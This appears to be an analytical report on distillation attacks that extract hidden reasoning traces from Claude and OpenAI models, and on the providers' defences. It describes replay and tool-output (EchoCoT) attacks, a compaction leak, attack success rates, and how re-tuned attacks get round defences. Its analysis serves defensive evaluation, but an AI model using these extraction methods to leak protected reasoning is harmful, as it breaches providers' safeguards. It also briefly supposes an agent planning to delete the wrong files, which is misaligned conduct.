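Logs are weakest as evidence of training, because training happens on someone else's computers. Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but in its account of the case it doesn't explain how it traced them to those models. This is Anthropic's most specific claim about training, and the results from Panfilov and colleagues can't support or weaken it because they didn't test any Qwen model for similarity.

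Anthropic also says Moonshot built its extraction pipeline to train its own models, and that some of the material came from Moonshot's customers. In one ten-day period, it says, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, presented the replies as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges. If so, Moonshot had plenty of Claude's visible answers to train on, which could explain why Kimi K3's answers resemble Claude's even if Moonshot used no hidden traces. The forwarding probably didn't distort the researchers' answer test, because they ran Kimi K3 through a separate hosting company, Fireworks.

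The dates limit what OpenAI's evidence can show about Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, more than a week before the surge of requests on 24 and 25 July, so anything recovered in the surge can't explain K3's resemblance to Sol. The low-volume activity from 1 July could have contributed in principle, but it began only about two weeks before the release.

The accusations don't fully match the similarity results either. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of targeting Claude's reasoning, yet neither of the DeepSeek models tested showed any clear similarity to Opus. The campaign Anthropic described in February involved only about 150,000 exchanges, which may have been too few to produce a detectable similarity. The training may also have used earlier Claude models with a different style.

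Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 was made by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. That month Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said it was "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial came before both the similarity analysis and the September reports, so it doesn't address the allegation about replayed reasoning. It is also only about how K3 was made, and a company could attempt extraction without using the results in that model.

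China's commerce ministry also denies that Chinese companies distilled American models, and argues that distillation is common in both countries, in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. Moonshot could make its own denial easier to check by letting an independent auditor inspect Kimi K3's training data. If the auditor also had access to Anthropic's records, they could search that data for the Claude transcripts that Anthropic says Moonshot collected.

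## How much still leaks after the providers' changes?

Most of the recovery rates published in 2026 were measured on systems that the providers have since changed. By late November, the replay method that Panfilov and colleagues used in July had stopped working for them, and OpenAI had reported that almost no attack in its own test could extract hidden reasoning from its newest model. But no outside group appears to have published a test of that model. Another leak at OpenAI went unfixed for at least seven weeks after researchers found it.

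### The fixes from August to November

The July replay attack stopped working, which shows that the providers had blocked one method, but not how much a different method could recover. The partner-hosted route used in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* still worked after the first fixes. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI said on 30 September that its next step was to give partner-hosted versions of its models the same protection as its own. It also needed more checks against attacks that use tool outputs, as EchoCoT does.

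The leak that stayed open involved compaction, in which a model compresses a long conversation into an encrypted item that the user can't read. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security firm Xint found in August that this item could carry a model's hidden reasoning, which an older OpenAI model would then write out. OpenAI's August fixes stopped one model from reading another's reasoning directly, but they didn't cover compaction because the same model had produced the reasoning and compressed the conversation.

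OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, and Xint published its findings three days later. OpenAI had already confirmed a compaction vulnerability in its September post, presumably the same one, so the leak probably stayed open for three weeks after the post. Xint recovered reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol at every effort setting it tried, which suggests that the flaw was not limited to short traces but doesn't show how often recovery succeeded or how complete the recovered texts were.

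Anthropic announced its own results on 12 October. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. That number would also fall if attackers gave up or moved to another provider, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays unverified reports that some did move to OpenAI. Anthropic can presumably count only the extraction it detects.

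Anthropic's changes vary by model, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Older Claude models can no longer read traces from recent ones, and only the organisation whose request produced a Sonnet 5.5 trace can use it. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created since 31 August can't change certain earlier parts of a conversation, which suggests that older accounts still can.

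OpenAI made its largest changes in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it presented on 17 November. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) explains that these models' reasoning is tied to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's system discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection can't read the new models' reasoning. This is close to what Matthew Green recommended in May.

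OpenAI also trains the models to refuse extraction requests and uses filters to look for leaked reasoning in their output, including the data they send to tools. EchoCoT obtains its text through tools, so the filters could block it, but there seems to be no published test of whether they do.

### What OpenAI's 0.2% measures

On 20 November, OpenAI reported the effect of its changes in a post on its website. The table shows the average success rate of attacks on two kinds of hidden reasoning.

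| Reasoning the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier prompt | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal evaluation with "strong automated red-teaming". The combined results cover six models that generated attacks and adjusted them based on the system's responses. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* adds that the test was black-box, so the attackers could see only what the system returned.

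Unlike outside researchers, OpenAI can check an extracted text against the true trace, but the percentages alone don't show how much of a trace an attack had to recover to count as a success. A rate of 0.2% would be a much stronger result if a few leaked sentences were enough than if the test required a nearly complete copy, because the stricter test would count attacks that recovered half a trace as failures. For the same reason, these rates can't be compared directly with the 90% level that Qu and colleagues use.

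The average may also hide differences between the attackers. If all six made the same number of attempts, one could have succeeded 1.2% of the time (5.4% for the current request) while the other five always failed.

Even so, the drop from 54.0% to 0.2% is too large to dismiss. In 16,000 attempts, it would reduce the number of successes from about 8,600 to about 32. Some of the improvement may come from the model rather than the safeguards, because OpenAI compared a new model with new safeguards to an older model with older ones.

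GPT-6 Astra is newer than any model Panfilov and colleagues tested, and it presumably had the August fixes. Yet OpenAI's attackers still extracted its earlier reasoning 54.0% of the time. The failure of the original replay attack in August was therefore a poor guide to how well OpenAI's models hid their reasoning.

EchoCoT targets reasoning from the current request, so the second row is the closer comparison. Qu and colleagues gave no success rate for an OpenAI model, but the 22.9% suggests that GPT-6 Astra was also vulnerable to similar attacks.

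### Which published rates are out of date

| Published result | System tested | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Panfilov and colleagues: 82–89% of traces within 5% of the reported length | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in early July | The researchers could no longer reproduce the attack as of August |
| *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*: 99.4–99.9% of traces matched in length | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini through a cloud company | OpenAI planned to extend its protection to partners; current status unclear |
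| Qu and colleagues: 9.5–36.5% of texts within 10% of the reported length | Five Gemini and Claude models, by August | Anthropic has since added filters and other restrictions; no repeat test appears to exist |
| OpenAI: 54.0% and 22.9% success | GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards | OpenAI is giving this model some of the new protections |
| OpenAI: 0.2% and 0.9% success | GPT-6.2 Astra | Latest published figures |
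| Qu and colleagues: 30.8–66.4% near-verbatim recovery | Dated versions of three open models | Still the best estimate for those versions |

The third row is the hardest to interpret. Qu and colleagues reported their findings to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but their paper doesn't describe any resulting fix. The route they used is also harder to close than block replay, because a model needs to keep its reasoning between tool calls. The rates they reported may still hold for some of the five models or may now be far too high.

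### Defences tested on open models

Qu and colleagues also tested several defences on their three open models, using 100 OpenThoughts questions. Deleting the trace prevented all near-verbatim recovery but isn't practical, so they tried defences that keep it.

One measure was a system instruction that told the model to distrust tool outputs and never to reveal, reproduce or archive its hidden reasoning. The provider would have to add this instruction, since the attacker is the customer. The other measures hid or falsified the token counts that help an attacker tune requests and choose the best candidate. The table gives success rates at level 90, in percent.

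| Defence | Attack | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-Plus | GLM-5.2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tuned | 66 | 24 | 48 | 46.0 |
| System instruction | Original | 15 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| System instruction | Re-tuned | 29 | 0 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning count hidden | Original | 25 | 2 | 17 | 14.7 |
| Reasoning count hidden | Re-tuned | 49 | 5 | 37 | 30.3 |
| All counts hidden | Hand-written, last candidate | 29 | 0 | 16 | 15.0 |
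| Reported count wrong by up to 10% | Not re-tuned | 31 | 1 | 19 | 17.0 |
| Reported count wrong by 20–30% | Not re-tuned | 27 | 0 | 12 | 13.0 |

The system instruction worked best, but its effect varied between models. Qwen and GLM leaked no near-verbatim traces even under the re-tuned attack, while DeepSeek still leaked 29 out of 100. The average across the three models, 9.7%, would mislead anyone relying on the instruction to protect DeepSeek.

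Hiding only the reasoning token count helped much less. The service still reported the total number of tokens for billing, so the attacker could subtract an estimate for the visible text and work out roughly how long the hidden trace was. A new search guided by that length succeeded on 30.3% of questions, about two thirds of the undefended rate.

Hiding every count reduced the success rate to between 12.0% and 15.0%. But this test used the weaker hand-written requests, which averaged 19.5% when the counts were available, so the defence seems to work mostly by preventing tuning. An attacker who had tuned requests before the provider hid the counts could keep using those requests, and Qu and colleagues don't report testing this.

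The results for falsified counts probably have the same problem. Changing a count by less than 10% would rarely change which of three candidates looks closest in length, so it can't easily explain a fall from 46.0% to 17.0%. Each model's rate is close to its rate with the hand-written requests, which suggests that the researchers used those requests here too. If so, the false counts themselves made little difference.

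#### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

An attack tuned on an undefended model exploits that model's particular behaviour. A new defence may block only the attack's wording, in which case testing it with the same wording overstates the protection. A real attacker would notice the failures and try something else. When Qu and colleagues let the attacker search again, the average success rate roughly doubled against both defences they tried this on.

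They didn't run a new search against hidden totals or falsified counts, so those low rates come only from attacks that had not been adapted to these defences. It is therefore premature for them to conclude that hiding all counts is among the most effective practical defences. An attacker could still tune requests using summaries, or on a similar model that reports its counts.

OpenAI's test is better in this respect because its attackers adapted. However, a low rate in an adaptive test is good evidence only about the routes the test includes. For example, the August fixes would have held up in any test limited to replaying blocks directly, but Xint got around them through a feature they didn't cover.

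### What hiding the signals costs

Removing reported token counts makes leakage harder to achieve and to measure. The counts help attackers, but they are also the main evidence outsiders have when they claim to have recovered a proprietary model's trace. Panfilov and colleagues relied on them for all 17 models. Without the counts, they could have shown that their texts were long and detailed, but not that most were about as long as the hidden traces.

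Falsifying the counts has a similar drawback. If a provider changed each count at random by up to 10% in either direction, about half of the extracted texts would miss the 5% limit that Panfilov and colleagues used, even if every text were a perfect copy. Over many traces the errors would largely cancel out, so the median ratio of extracted to reported length would stay close to 1. Researchers could still tell that the method worked in general, but not which texts were complete. OpenAI's rounding to multiples of 64 already has a similar but milder effect on short traces.

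The provider loses nothing, because it can still read the true traces. If outsiders have no counts or summaries, they must rely almost entirely on the provider for a figure such as 0.2%. Giving exact counts to approved researchers would be one way to allow outside checks without helping every attacker.

Another reason to keep the counts is that customers need them to check the charge for hidden tokens. If a provider reported only a monthly total, individual traces would be harder to measure, but customers would also find it harder to tell which task was expensive.

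#### Summaries and oversight

Qu and colleagues didn't test hiding the summaries as a defence, but their main experiment suggests it could help a great deal. Across the three models, the tuned requests averaged 24.4% success when the search used only lengths and 46.4% when it also used summaries. Each figure comes from a single search per model, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but summaries may be at least as useful to an attacker as token counts.

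Summaries are also useful for training. OKdiario describes an internal OpenAI study in which a student model trained on exact traces usually did better at first than one trained on summaries and other visible output. After further training, the student trained on exact traces stayed ahead only at the highest computing budget tested, and the other student did better at lower budgets. A provider that wants to prevent distillation therefore has a reason to withhold summaries too.

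Hiding reasoning traces would leave users with less information about what an agent is doing. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace errors in complex automated work. He says the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, and that seeing it can let someone stop the agent before it does damage.

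O'Shei offers no data, but the argument is plausible. It is mainly an objection to hiding reasoning at all, because OpenAI's users couldn't officially read the full traces even before November. A token count is a poor substitute for this purpose. Users can tell from it that an agent spent unusually long on a step, but not that the agent was planning to delete the wrong files. A summary might show that plan if it describes the reasoning accurately.
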